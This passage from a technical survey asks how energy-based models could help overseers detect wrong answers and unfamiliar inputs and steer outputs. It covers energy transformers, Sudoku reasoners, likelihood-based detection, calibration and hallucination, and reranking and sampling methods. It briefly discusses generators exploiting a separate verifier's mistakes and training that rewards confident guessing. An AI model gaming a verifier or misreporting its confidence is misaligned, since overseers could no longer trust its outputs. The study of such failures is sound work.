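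Gladstone and colleagues argue that the energy tracks uncertainty. In the few example sentences they plot, easy tokens such as "the" and "but" have low energies, while "fox" and "problem" have higher energies that do not settle. In another example, a familiar passage has lower energies than random text, which they interpret as the model knowing what it doesn't know. In a video, the energy falls when a blue garment comes into view and rises when it leaves.

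These plots compare energies across contexts, but the training doesn't require energies from different contexts to be on the same scale. A network may learn comparable energies anyway, and the examples suggest that this one did to some extent. But a few examples can't show how often a wrong prediction gets a low energy. An ordinary transformer's next-token probabilities would also be more spread out before "fox" than before "the". A useful test would check, over many thousands of predictions, whether the energy identifies errors better than those probabilities do.

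Some outside evidence comes from a model with a different design. Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (*NRGPT*, 2026) modified a GPT-style model so that its layers move tokens across an energy landscape. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) compared that model's energy with human reading times. The energy captured some difficulties that researchers otherwise need two measures to explain, one based on token probabilities and one on attention. This suggests that an energy can reflect how hard a text is to process, but a text that is easy to process can still be false.

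Energy differences between candidates for the same prompt and the size of the gradient do not depend on c(x), so an overseer has better grounds for using them than for using the raw energy.

### One network that produces and grades the answer

In an EBT, the same function generates and scores each prediction. An overseer might prefer a separate verifier because it would be independent of the generator. Gladstone and colleagues argue that when a generator searches for answers that a separate verifier scores highly, it can find ones that exploit the verifier's mistakes. They argue that joining the two in a single model avoids these adversarial dynamics.

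A plausible explanation for this is that training runs the descent and penalises the model for errors in the prediction it reaches. If a region of low energy draws the descent towards a wrong prediction, the loss rises and the weights are adjusted to correct it. A verifier trained separately may never be trained on the wrong candidates that it would score well.

The experiments support a weaker claim. Early in training, choosing the best of ten candidates sometimes gave worse results than choosing the best of two. The researchers think the larger set was more likely to contain a bad prediction with a low energy. With more training data, the problem shrank and the larger set became more useful. On the bracket-matching task, the benefit of choosing among five candidates also grew during training, from 4–8% to 10–14%, but the researchers did not see this trend on their other benchmarks.

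Even without adversarial candidates, the generator and the grader share mistakes. Suppose that 10 of a model's 100 answers are wrong. In four, the descent stopped before reaching the lowest energy. In the other six, the lowest energy is at a wrong answer, perhaps because the training text repeats a misconception. Comparing energies can correct at most the first four. For the other six, more steps and more candidates only make the wrong answer more likely to be selected. An external check, such as running a program's tests, can also fail, but there is no particular reason to expect it to fail on the same answers.

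Gladstone and colleagues also suggest using an EBT to check predictions from an ordinary model. The two models would then share fewer mistakes. But the candidates would no longer come from the descent the EBT was trained on, so the adversarial problem could return.

### Energy-Based Reasoners

*Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping group, trains the stopping signal to indicate correctness. It uses an energy to score the internal state of a looped model, which refines that state by running the same layers repeatedly. Each loop moves the state a step toward lower energy. A simple readout can turn the state into an answer at every step, so a person can see the current guess even though the state itself is a set of unlabelled vectors.

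Training includes a convergence loss that rewards the model for settling when its answer is right and for continuing to move when the answer is wrong. At inference, the model stops once the gradient is small. Adding a constant to the energy does not change the gradient, so this stopping rule avoids the problem of comparing raw energies across puzzles. The model uses the energy itself to choose among several attempts at the same puzzle.

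On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard puzzles, a model with 1.8 million parameters solved 99.4% in one attempt and 99.9% when it kept the lowest-energy answer of five. Choosing by energy worked better than choosing the attempt that had settled most, and almost as well as always picking a correct attempt when there was one. Early stopping cut the computation to less than a tenth without lowering accuracy.

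The paper reports that the model used 345 times less inference compute than the next-best model, Equilibrium Reasoners, which reached 99.8% accuracy by making 128 attempts at each puzzle. Those attempts took about 210 trillion operations, while eight attempts by the energy-based model took 0.61 trillion. The ratio depends heavily on which model is used for comparison. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, measured another looped model, Tiny Recursive Message Passing, at 99.87% with 4.57 trillion operations. In their tests the energy-based model took 0.34 trillion for almost the same accuracy, about 14 times fewer.

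The ablations suggest that both the energy and the convergence loss matter. When Chen and colleagues replaced the downhill steps with a directly learned update, single-attempt accuracy fell from 98.96% to 60.05%. Removing the convergence loss reduced it to 45.32%, while replacing that loss with a separately trained stopping component gave 92.42%.

In one case, researchers used the energy to find a fault. The energy in this model is a sum of terms, one for each cell of the puzzle. On mazes, the researchers noticed that cells on the path had negative terms, so a long detour could have a lower energy than the shortest route. They changed the formula to keep every term at zero or above, so that path cells added to the energy and detours raised it. They could diagnose the fault because the terms corresponded to cells and everyone agreed on what a good path was. An energy over the internal state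 of a general language model would have neither advantage by default.

### Outside tests and a smaller energy

Hoover and colleagues retrained the Energy-Based Reasoner with its published code and got 99.85% on Sudoku-Extreme, close to the original result. In their test, its stopping rule stopped on 99.35% of the puzzles, and 0.21% of the boards it stopped on were wrong, or about 860 in a test set of 412,786. Three other models with learned stopping components had higher error rates, between 0.62% and 2.37%. Tiny Recursive Message Passing had a lower one, 0.05%, but it stopped on fewer puzzles and does not compute an energy.

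The rule did not transfer to a different set of mazes. In those mazes, the gradient stayed at about ten times the threshold even when the answer was right, so the signal never appeared. An overseer would have to retest such a threshold for each kind of task.

The same researchers trained a much smaller energy function, which assigns a penalty to each pair of cells and their values. It solved 99.996% of the Sudoku puzzles after 42 milliseconds of training. Its weights are readable, and they show that it learned a penalty for repeating a digit in exactly the 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box, without being given the layout of the board. Its search stops when the energy is no higher than that of the solved training puzzles, and in the tests it never stopped on a wrong board. A single threshold works because correct boards break no rules, so they all have nearly the same energy.

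Hoover and colleagues found that a hand-written energy with one distinct weight solves every Sudoku puzzle in the test set. A person can check this energy, but that depends on the task being simple. Hoover and colleagues warn that high scores on such benchmarks do not show that a method will scale to harder reasoning.

For language, the outside evidence is much thinner. Ten months after the original paper, Rudraraju (2026) wrote in a blog post, *Energy-Based Transformers*, that no independent laboratory had published a replication. *Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory* (2026) builds on the EBT's inference procedure but does not repeat the scaling experiments. NRGPT, from another group, handles ordinary web text, which shows that the EBT is not the only workable energy-based language model. But Dehmamy and colleagues found that the conditions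 under which NRGPT performs true gradient descent do not necessarily give the best performance, which complicates the case for descent. None of this work tests an EBT at the size of a current commercial model.

### What Logical Intelligence has published about Kona

The most prominent commercial claims for energy-based reasoning come from Logical Intelligence, which announced its Kona 1.0 model and planned pilot projects in energy, manufacturing and semiconductors in January 2026. LeCun joined the company's leadership at the same time. SpaceDaily reported that the company's founder, Eve Bodnia, said the model showed "the first credible signs of AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

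Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) describes Kona, which produces a complete line of reasoning at once, as continuous vectors instead of words, and uses a learned energy to revise it. The company says the energy also applies to unfinished reasoning and can locate the step that introduced a contradiction. If so, an overseer could inspect the faulty step instead of rejecting the whole answer. But the post does not give Kona's architecture, its number of parameters or any measurement of how often the energy finds the right step. The near-perfect score it mentions on PutnamBench, a test of formal mathematical proofs, is from Aleph, a separate system that coordinates language models and other tools.

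Logical Intelligence's main published result is a Sudoku demonstration. According to *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026), Kona solved 96.2% of hard puzzles in an average of 313 milliseconds. Language models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% overall, and the best solved 6.9%. The company reports computing costs of about $4 for Kona and around $11,000 for the language models.

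The company had turned off code execution, so the language models could not write a short program to solve the puzzles. This is a reasonable way to test reasoning without tools, but it provides little evidence about the systems that businesses would use. The company attributes the language models' failure to a structural limit of generating text token by token, and argues that an architecture that fails at Sudoku could not supervise industrial controls. The equivalence result of Blondel and colleagues is evidence against such a limit, and a language model that can run code can pass the Sudoku to a conventional solver. Success at Sudoku also does not require a large reasoning model, since the pairwise energy of Hoover and colleagues does well with fewer than 8,000 nonzero weights, though on a different set of puzzles.

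A learned energy cannot provide certainty by itself, although Logical Intelligence's product page, *Kona 1.0*, advertises "Certainty, Not Probability". Kona failed on 3.8% of the puzzles in the company's own demonstration. An overseer would want to know what energy it gave to those failures, but the company's account of the demonstration does not include this. If the energy was high every time, it could at least have been used to warn users.

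## Whether a model's likelihoods warn of unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An overseer can use a model's probabilities as a warning in two ways. A low probability for an input, p(x), could show that the input is unlike the training data, which makes the model's behaviour harder to predict. Researchers call this use of p(x) out-of-distribution detection. A low probability for an answer given the input, p(y | x), could show that the answer is probably wrong, if the model is calibrated.

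A model that estimates the input probability p(x) very well can be useless for catching wrong answers. Suppose customers often ask a delivery company's chatbot whether their parcel will arrive today, and about half of those parcels do. The question is common, so a perfect model of the inputs gives it a high probability, but a yes-or-no answer based on the question alone is wrong about half the time. The sum 48,213 + 1 is easy to answer, but it may never have appeared in the data, so the same model gives it a very low probability. A filter that rejects inputs with low p(x) would therefore accept the parcel question and reject the sum, even though the answer to the sum is more reliable.

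*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) treats detecting wrong answers and detecting unfamiliar inputs as separate problems, although some scores work for both. An overseer usually has to solve both, because calibration on familiar inputs may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Neural networks can be confidently wrong far from their training data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, and statistical guarantees based on familiar cases no longer hold when the data change.

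### Image models that preferred the wrong dataset

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a natural safeguard can fail badly. The safeguard is to train a generative model on the expected inputs and refuse any input with a low likelihood. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Glow gives exact likelihoods because it turns images into simple random noise by a reversible transformation.

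Glow needed 3.46 bits per dimension for new CIFAR-10 photographs but only 2.39 for the house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the average gap is about 3,300 bits, and the model gave a typical house number a likelihood about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical photograph. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits.

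The effect also appeared in PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, and in a variational autoencoder, so neither computing likelihoods exactly nor using latent variables prevented it. It lasted throughout training, and averaging five separately trained models did not remove it. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the photographs. Images of a single colour got the highest likelihood of all.

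The researchers first suspected that the cause was the part of Glow's formula that measures how much the transformation stretches space, but a version in which this part was the same for every image still gave the house numbers higher likelihoods. Their approximate analysis of that version suggested that the cause was the data. Pixel values have about the same average in both datasets but vary less in SVHN, so the house numbers lie inside the region that the photographs cover, nearer its centre. As this explanation predicts, moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised an image's likelihood.

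A bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions behaves the same way. With 3,072 independent variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the density is highest where all of them are zero, about e¹⁵³⁶ times the density at a typical sample. Yet samples almost never fall near that point, because the squares of a sample's variables add up to about 3,072. An overseer who looked only for low densities would accept the all-zero point as the most ordinary input possible.

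### Comparing two likelihoods

Ren and colleagues proposed a different explanation and a repair in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019). They argued that the background of an image dominates its likelihood, and they trained a second model, p₀, on randomly perturbed copies of the training images to capture the background alone. The new score is

log p(x) − log p₀(x)

If the likelihood is the product of a background part and a foreground part, and both models learn the background equally well, the background part cancels in the ratio of their likelihoods. This leaves only the evidence that the foreground resembles the training data.

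For distinguishing clothing from handwritten digits, the score raised the AUROC from 0.091 to 0.996. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5, so at 0.091 the plain likelihood usually ranked the unfamiliar input higher.

The repair requires some idea of what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. For the CIFAR-10 test, Ren and colleagues tuned their method on greyscale versions of the photographs as a stand-in for unfamiliar data. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) shows that several other repairs are also likelihood ratios that use such a stand-in. *Resultant* (2024) derives that the subtraction helps on average only when the background model itself gives unfamiliar inputs a higher likelihood than familiar ones. Someone therefore has to identify the background statistics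 and train a model of them, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out.

The overseer of a legal chatbot could check for unfamiliar questions by comparing each question's likelihood under a model of the usual legal questions with its likelihood under a general language model. A prompt that repeats one word a hundred times might score highly under both models, and taking the ratio of the two likelihoods would remove that advantage. But an unusual legal question in ordinary legal language could still go undetected.

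### The energy inside a classifier

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, found a way to get both p(x) and p(y | x) from one network. An image classifier outputs one number for each class y, the logit f(x)[y], and turns the logits into class probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)[y]) / (sum over classes of exp(f(x)[class]))

Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing here, so the overall level of the logits is free to carry other information. Grathwohl and colleagues use it to represent how common the input is. They treat each logit as the negative energy of the image and the class together:

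p(x, y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

Adding up over the classes gives p(x), and its energy is

E(x) = −log( sum over y of exp(f(x)[y]) )

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives the ordinary class probabilities. Suppose a two-class classifier outputs logits of 5 and 1 for one image, and 0 and −4 for another. It gives the first class a probability of 98% in both cases, but the energies are −5.02 and −0.02, so the model assigns the first image a probability e⁵, or about 150, times as high.

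Ordinary classifier training does not determine this difference, much as training an Energy-Based Transformer leaves a free constant for each prompt. Joint training determines it by maximising log p(y | x) + log p(x). The first term is the usual classification objective. The second trains the energy by maximum likelihood, which requires samples from the model. Grathwohl and colleagues draw these samples with 20 noisy gradient steps per update. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training iteration, so joint training takes more than 20 times as much computation as ordinary training.

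Joint training improved calibration most where the ordinary classifier was worst calibrated. On CIFAR-100, *Generative Max-Mahalanobis Classifiers for Image Classification, Generation and More* (2021) reports an expected calibration error of 22.3% for an ordinary classifier and 4.9% for the joint model. On the house numbers, the ordinary classifier's error was already only 1.9%, and the joint model's was 2.1%. Joint training reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74.2% to 72.2%. An overseer who sends uncertain cases to a person might accept that loss, because the ordinary classifier's confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes.

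The detection results were weaker. The table gives the AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on three other image sets. The last row is for an improved joint model from *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (Yang, Su and Ji, 2022).

| Model and score | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
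| Ordinary classifier, highest class probability | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary classifier, energy | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Joint model (2019), energy | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Improved joint model (2022), energy | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The 2019 model's energy did far better than Glow's likelihood on house numbers. An overseer would have done better still, on all three sets, by using the energy of an ordinary classifier without joint training. Engineers still use this method, which takes less compute. *TriScore* (2026) combines the energy of a frozen classifier with two other checks and needs only familiar data to set its thresholds.

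The joint model's energy also responded to superficial features. Within a class, the generated images with the highest likelihood all had white backgrounds and centred objects. On completely black images, the model's AUROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing.

### Unstable training and later improvements

The 2019 models regularly diverged in training. Occasionally the sampler produced an image with an unusually high energy, whose gradient was orders of magnitude larger than the others and destabilised training. Grathwohl and colleagues tried clipping the gradients and discarding such images, but every fix of this kind they found also harmed the results. They usually restarted from a saved checkpoint with a different random seed, and late in training they doubled the number of sampling steps to 40. They warn that it can be hard to verify that such a model is learning at all, because no one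 can compute its normalised likelihood. If the model generates images, people can at least inspect the samples.

*No MCMC for me* (2020) replaces the sampler with a second network that generates the samples, but the results depend on how much weight the classification objective gets. One setting gave good images but poor classification, while another classified better but improved the images less.

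Yang and colleagues kept the sampler and made training stable with as few as five sampling steps. They used an optimiser that searches for weights that still perform well when changed slightly, and they stopped training the energy on cropped and padded images, which had blurred the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-10, their model's calibration error was 2.0%, compared with 4.2% for the original joint model and 5.5% for an ordinary classifier. Its accuracy was 96.1%, close to the ordinary classifier's 96.2%. But an ordinary classifier trained with the same optimiser reached 97.2%, and the ordinary classifiers in the table predate that optimiser. Some of the gain in detection may therefore come from the optimiser rather than joint training.

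Yang and colleagues report that moving from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixel images requires more sampling steps, and that the computation required still rules out large benchmarks such as ImageNet. In November 2026, *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* noted that researchers had tested these models almost exclusively on images. The evidence that joint energy training improves oversight therefore comes mainly from small images.

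### Joint energy training for language classifiers

The main exception is a study of text classifiers, *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2021). The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained text encoder, on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Gradient steps do not work directly on words, so the team trained the energy by noise contrastive estimation, in which the model learns to tell real texts from imitations. GPT-2, a small language model, generated the imitations by filling in real texts with 40% of their content masked.

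In this set-up, the network learns the log of the ratio of p(x) to the imitation model's probability for x, up to a constant. This is a likelihood ratio like that of Ren and colleagues, with GPT-2 as the background model.

Joint training reduced the average calibration error across nine test sets from 0.102 to 0.063, with almost no change in accuracy. Temperature scaling, a standard method that divides all logits by one number chosen on held-out labelled data, gave 0.072. A more elaborate correction using the same held-out data gave 0.052. Joint training needed no held-out data, which is useful when labels are scarce, but an overseer with a few hundred labelled examples could get similar calibration without joint training.

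On film reviews, the jointly trained classifiers were less confident about texts with higher energy. For one sarcastic review, joint training lowered the confidence in the wrong label from 99.4% to 65.5%. The link between energy and confidence did not appear on every dataset, so it can't fully explain the improvement. These classifiers also choose from a few labels, which is much easier than judging a chatbot's free-form answers.

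### Calibration of generative language models

For free-form answers, the probability of one wording is a poor measure of a model's confidence. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" 20% of the time each, and "Lyon" 40% of the time. "Lyon" is the most likely wording, even though the model gives the correct answer 60% of the time.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, researchers at Apple measured a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations this way. By this measure, base models are well calibrated when they answer directly.

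The researchers propose an explanation based on the training loss. If a model were 70% confident on questions where it was right only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by assigning slightly less probability to its top answers. Next-token training should make this simple correction, but only if the model can estimate how likely each answer is before it writes the first token. To test this, the researchers trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

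Reward-based training removes this pressure towards calibration. If the evidence makes answer A 60% likely and answer B 40% likely, and a correct answer scores one point, a model that always answers A averages 0.6 points per question, while one that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time averages 0.52. Training therefore pushes the model towards complete confidence. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

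The type of post-training affects calibration. The Apple researchers compared three versions of the same seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example conversations were better calibrated than a third version, which had further training on people's preferences between answers. There is no obvious reason why an energy-based model given the same preference training would avoid this effect.

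Reasoning changes whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Base models that reason step by step are underconfident in school mathematics because their most common answer is almost always right but often makes up much less than 100% of the samples. Post-trained models with a chain of thought were underconfident on school problems and overconfident on competition problems. An overseer therefore can't apply the same correction to every task.

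It is less clear whether models state their confidence accurately in words. The Apple researchers noted in late 2025 that existing evidence did not settle whether such statements are calibrated without special training. Three recent papers describe such training, and none of their methods requires a new architecture. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) both use reinforcement learning with rewards meant to improve calibration. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) instead converts a desired distribution over whole answers into a target for each next token.

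### Why calibrated models still produce falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that good calibration makes some falsehoods unavoidable for a base model. If a model has to state a person's birthday that it hasn't learned, the best it can do is give each of 365 dates an equal probability. It is then perfectly calibrated, since each date is right one time in 365, but 99.7% of the dates it writes are wrong.

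Their general result links writing to a simpler task, which is to tell valid texts from errors when half the examples are of each kind. The model's own probabilities serve as the classifier, with every text above a certain threshold counted as valid. For a base model trained on error-free text,

error rate ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − (valid texts / possible errors) − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration at the threshold, and ordinary training keeps it small. In the birthday example, the model can't separate the right date from the others, so it misclassifies half the examples. With one valid date, 364 wrong ones and δ = 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, which is also 99.7%.

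For facts that follow no pattern, a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof of this bound applies to any model fitted to the distribution of text, whether or not it writes one token at a time, so an energy-based or latent-variable model would make these errors too.

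A model could avoid the errors by saying "I don't know", but it would then no longer match its training text. In this argument, calibration means matching the distribution of documents rather than the truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the 2024 version of the theory, a fact is a statement that the document distribution can produce.

An overseer can often catch this kind of error by asking the same question again, because the model's guesses tend to vary. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Each answer looked confident on its own. Post-training that concentrates the probability on one guess would make this check less useful.

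Kalai and colleagues argue that such guesses persist after post-training largely because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always beats abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

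"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question state a confidence threshold t, with correct answers earning 1 point, abstentions earning 0 and wrong answers losing t / (1 − t) points. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 95% sure expects 0.95 − 0.05 · 9 = 0.5 points and should answer, while one that is 80% sure expects −1 and should abstain. This proves which behaviour scores best, but does not measure how much grading contributes to wrong answers in real models. Still, grading is a cause that developers could change while keeping autoregressive models.

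### What an overseer can compute in each family

| Family | Score for an input | Confidence in the meaning of a free-form answer |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Exact log-likelihood | Sample repeatedly and group the answers |
| Explicit latent-variable | Lower bound, with a gap that varies between inputs | Sample repeatedly and group the answers |
| Energy-based | Log-likelihood plus an unknown constant | The same, but each sample is expensive |

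In a model of p(x), the missing constant Z is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by energy gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood. An overseer can therefore set a detection threshold on familiar data without knowing Z. In a likelihood ratio, Z also only shifts the threshold. Z does matter when the overseer wants to check how well the model fits new data or compare two models.

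Ranking inputs by a lower bound on their log-likelihood can give a different order from ranking them by the log-likelihood itself. Suppose a variational autoencoder gives two inputs bounds of −100 and −105, and the gaps to the true log-likelihoods are 1 and 8. The true values are then −99 and −97, so the second input looks less familiar but is more probable under the model. The gap may be especially large on unfamiliar inputs, because the encoder wasn't trained on them. A larger gap lowers the score, which could happen to help detection, but the overseer can't tell how much of a low score comes from the input and how much from the encoder.

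An exact likelihood avoids both problems, but PixelCNN had one and still assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers. For unfamiliar inputs, what a model has learned to treat as typical therefore matters more than whether its score is exact. For wrong answers, the autoregressive model has a practical advantage, because the best-tested measure of confidence needs dozens of independent samples for each question. An energy-based model can match the autoregressive model with little computation when there are only a few possible answers, as the joint classifiers do, but for free-form text it would have to run a slow sampler 50 times. None of the three scores is the probability that a statement is true, which Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI is meant to estimate directly.

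## Steering a language model's output with an added energy function

An operator can add an energy function to an ordinary language model. The language model stays autoregressive and keeps its weights, while the energy function scores each complete reply and penalises it if it breaks the operator's rules. To change a rule, the operator edits only the energy function. Every reply takes more computation than it would with the language model alone.

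### The target distribution

If x is the prompt and y a complete reply, the combined model gives the reply the probability

p(y | x) = p_LM(y | x) · exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x)

where p_LM is the language model's own probability. A reply with zero energy keeps its weight, an energy of 3 multiplies the weight by about 0.05, and an infinite energy rules the reply out. Z(x) is the average of exp(−E) over the replies that the language model would write. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trains a model towards this same distribution, whereas the methods below leave the model unchanged and do the work each time it answers.

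Energies for separate rules add because the probabilities of separate conditions multiply, as Dai and Du derive from Bayes' rule. Suppose a scorer for each rule estimates the probability that a reply satisfies it, and the rule's energy is the negative logarithm of that probability. If a reply satisfies one rule with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5, it satisfies both with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The corresponding total energy is 0.11 + 0.69 = 0.80.

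The multiplication is valid only if the rules are independent given the reply. They are independent if the text alone determines whether each rule is met, as with "contains no account number". Two toxicity classifiers trained on the same labels are not independent, so adding their energies would penalise a single insult twice.

Adding energies can save a lot of training. To cover every combination of ten optional rules, an operator would need to train only ten scorers instead of fine-tuning 1,024 models. Dai and Du warn that each component must be accurate where all the conditions hold at once, but its training data may contain few such examples.

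### An example with four replies

Suppose a bank's assistant has four possible replies to a customer, and two of them disclose an account number. The operator assigns an energy of 3 to each reply that discloses the number.

| Reply | Discloses number | Base probability | Energy | Base probability × exp(−E) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.50 | 3 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| B | Yes | 0.30 | 3 | 0.015 | 0.06 |
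| C | No | 0.15 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.63 |
| D | No | 0.05 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.21 |

The fifth column adds up to Z, about 0.24. The probability of a disclosure falls from 80% to 17%, and an energy of 6 would lower it to 1%. Reply C is still three times as likely as D, so the penalty has not changed the relative probabilities of the acceptable replies.

These figures assume exact sampling. Suppose instead that the system draws two replies from the language model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(−E). Both replies disclose the number 64% of the time, so the system must return one that does. Another 32% of the time only one reply discloses it, and the system picks that reply in about 5% of those cases. The overall disclosure rate is 66%, far from the intended 17%. Doubling the penalty to 6 lowers the rate only to 64%, because a higher penalty doesn't help when both replies disclose the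 number. Drawing ten replies with the original penalty lowers it to 27%.

The operator could make the rule strict and return nothing when every candidate fails. There would be no disclosures, but with two draws the customer would get no reply 64% of the time. Z is then the share of replies that pass. As Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) note in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, finding a passing reply takes 1/Z attempts on average, which is five here.

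The same method works much better on a model that already behaves well. If only 1% of replies disclosed a number, two draws would both do so once in 10,000 cases. In general, the number of samples needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the distribution that supplies the candidates.

### Reranking complete replies

The simplest sampling method is to draw complete replies and then choose among them. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, used it to make a language model's text more like human writing. They kept the language model fixed and used noise contrastive estimation to train a second network to tell human text from the language model's own continuations. With enough data and capacity, this network learns the exact correction to the language model. They called the energy "residual"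 because it covers only what the language model gets wrong.

To write a continuation, the system samples many candidates from the language model, computes the energy E of each, and returns one with probability proportional to exp(−E). Candidates the language model considers likely already appear more often among the samples, so the final choice does not weight them by the model's probability again.

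The researchers gave the model 120 tokens of a news article and had it write the next 40. The language model alone had a perplexity of 17.6, and a larger autoregressive model with 408 million parameters had 15.7. Adding an energy network to the original model lowered its perplexity to about 14.6, with 328 million parameters in total. That perplexity is an estimate because it depends on Z. In a human evaluation, the combined model did better than the larger autoregressive model on 58% of passages. An energy network that read the text only from left to right did no better than the larger model, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from reading the whole continuation in both directions.

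For the human evaluation, the system drew 10,000 candidates for each continuation, so it generated 400,000 tokens for every 40 it kept. Deng and colleagues warn that the method can only choose among texts the language model writes, so the search would be very inefficient with a weak model.

Best-of-N, a common variant, draws N replies and returns the one with the lowest energy. Dai and Du's formula for its output distribution implies that no reply can become more than N times as likely as it was under the language model. In the bank example, best-of-two raises the share of safe replies from 20% to 36%, just under the limit of 40%. The same limit applies to harmful replies, so a small N restricts how much more likely a faulty scorer can make them.

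Reranking needs only the text of the replies, so an operator can apply it to a commercial model without access to its weights or token probabilities. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) uses the same target in reward-guided "energy-based decoding", which it describes as a way to test what a pretrained model can do before any fine-tuning.

### Gradient steps on relaxed text

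A system can also start from one draft and edit it towards lower energy. Gradient steps do not work directly on words, so *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) gives each position a score for every token in the vocabulary. During the search, a position might be 70% "cat" and 30% "dog".

The procedure starts from a draft by the language model. Each step computes the total energy, a weighted sum of terms for fluency and for requirements such as including certain words. It then adjusts every position slightly to lower the energy and adds random noise. After 2,000 steps with gradually less noise, the system picks an actual token for each position from those the language model considers most likely there. For some tasks, it can also pick the required words.

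Every position can change at every step, so the end of a text can influence its beginning. This helped with writing the missing middle sentence of a story. Human judges rated the coherence of the result 2.96 out of 5, compared with 2.70 when GPT-2 saw only the opening. In another test, the output contained 94.5% of the required words, compared with 91.0% for NeuroLogic, a search method designed for that task. But judges rated its fluency 2.07 out of 3, below NeuroLogic's 2.53.

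The terms also conflicted with each other. In the story task, removing the term for shared keywords raised the grammar rating from 4.17 to 4.54 but lowered coherence from 2.83 to 2.69. An operator who adds a rule should therefore expect the output to get worse in some other way.

Generating one sentence took about 34 seconds with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. The scorer must also be differentiable and accept a blend of words at each position, which rules out checks such as running a program's tests. The last step, choosing actual words, departs from the target distribution. Even an explicit term in the energy does not guarantee that a requirement is met, since 5.5% of the required words were missing from the output.

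### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) evaluates drafts while the model is still writing them. The system keeps several partial replies, called particles, and repeats three steps:

1. Extend each draft by a token or a line.
2. Weight each draft by how promising it looks.
3. Resample the drafts, so that promising ones are copied and weak ones tend to disappear.

The ideal measure of a draft's promise is the average of exp(−E) over all the ways the language model might finish it. Suppose replies A and B in the bank example both begin "Your account", while C and D begin "Please log in". The first opening always leads to a disclosure, so its lookahead value is 0.05, and the second has a value of 1. Multiplying these values by the base probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and normalizing gives the first opening a 17% chance, which matches the target. With perfect lookahead, a single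 draft would be enough.

Computing this average exactly would mean considering every possible ending, so practical systems estimate it. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, trained a network to predict it. Training raises the network's value for the openings of replies that fit the target and lowers it for openings it currently scores too high. This resembles maximum-likelihood training of an energy-based model. A rule change requires retraining this lookahead network but not the language model.

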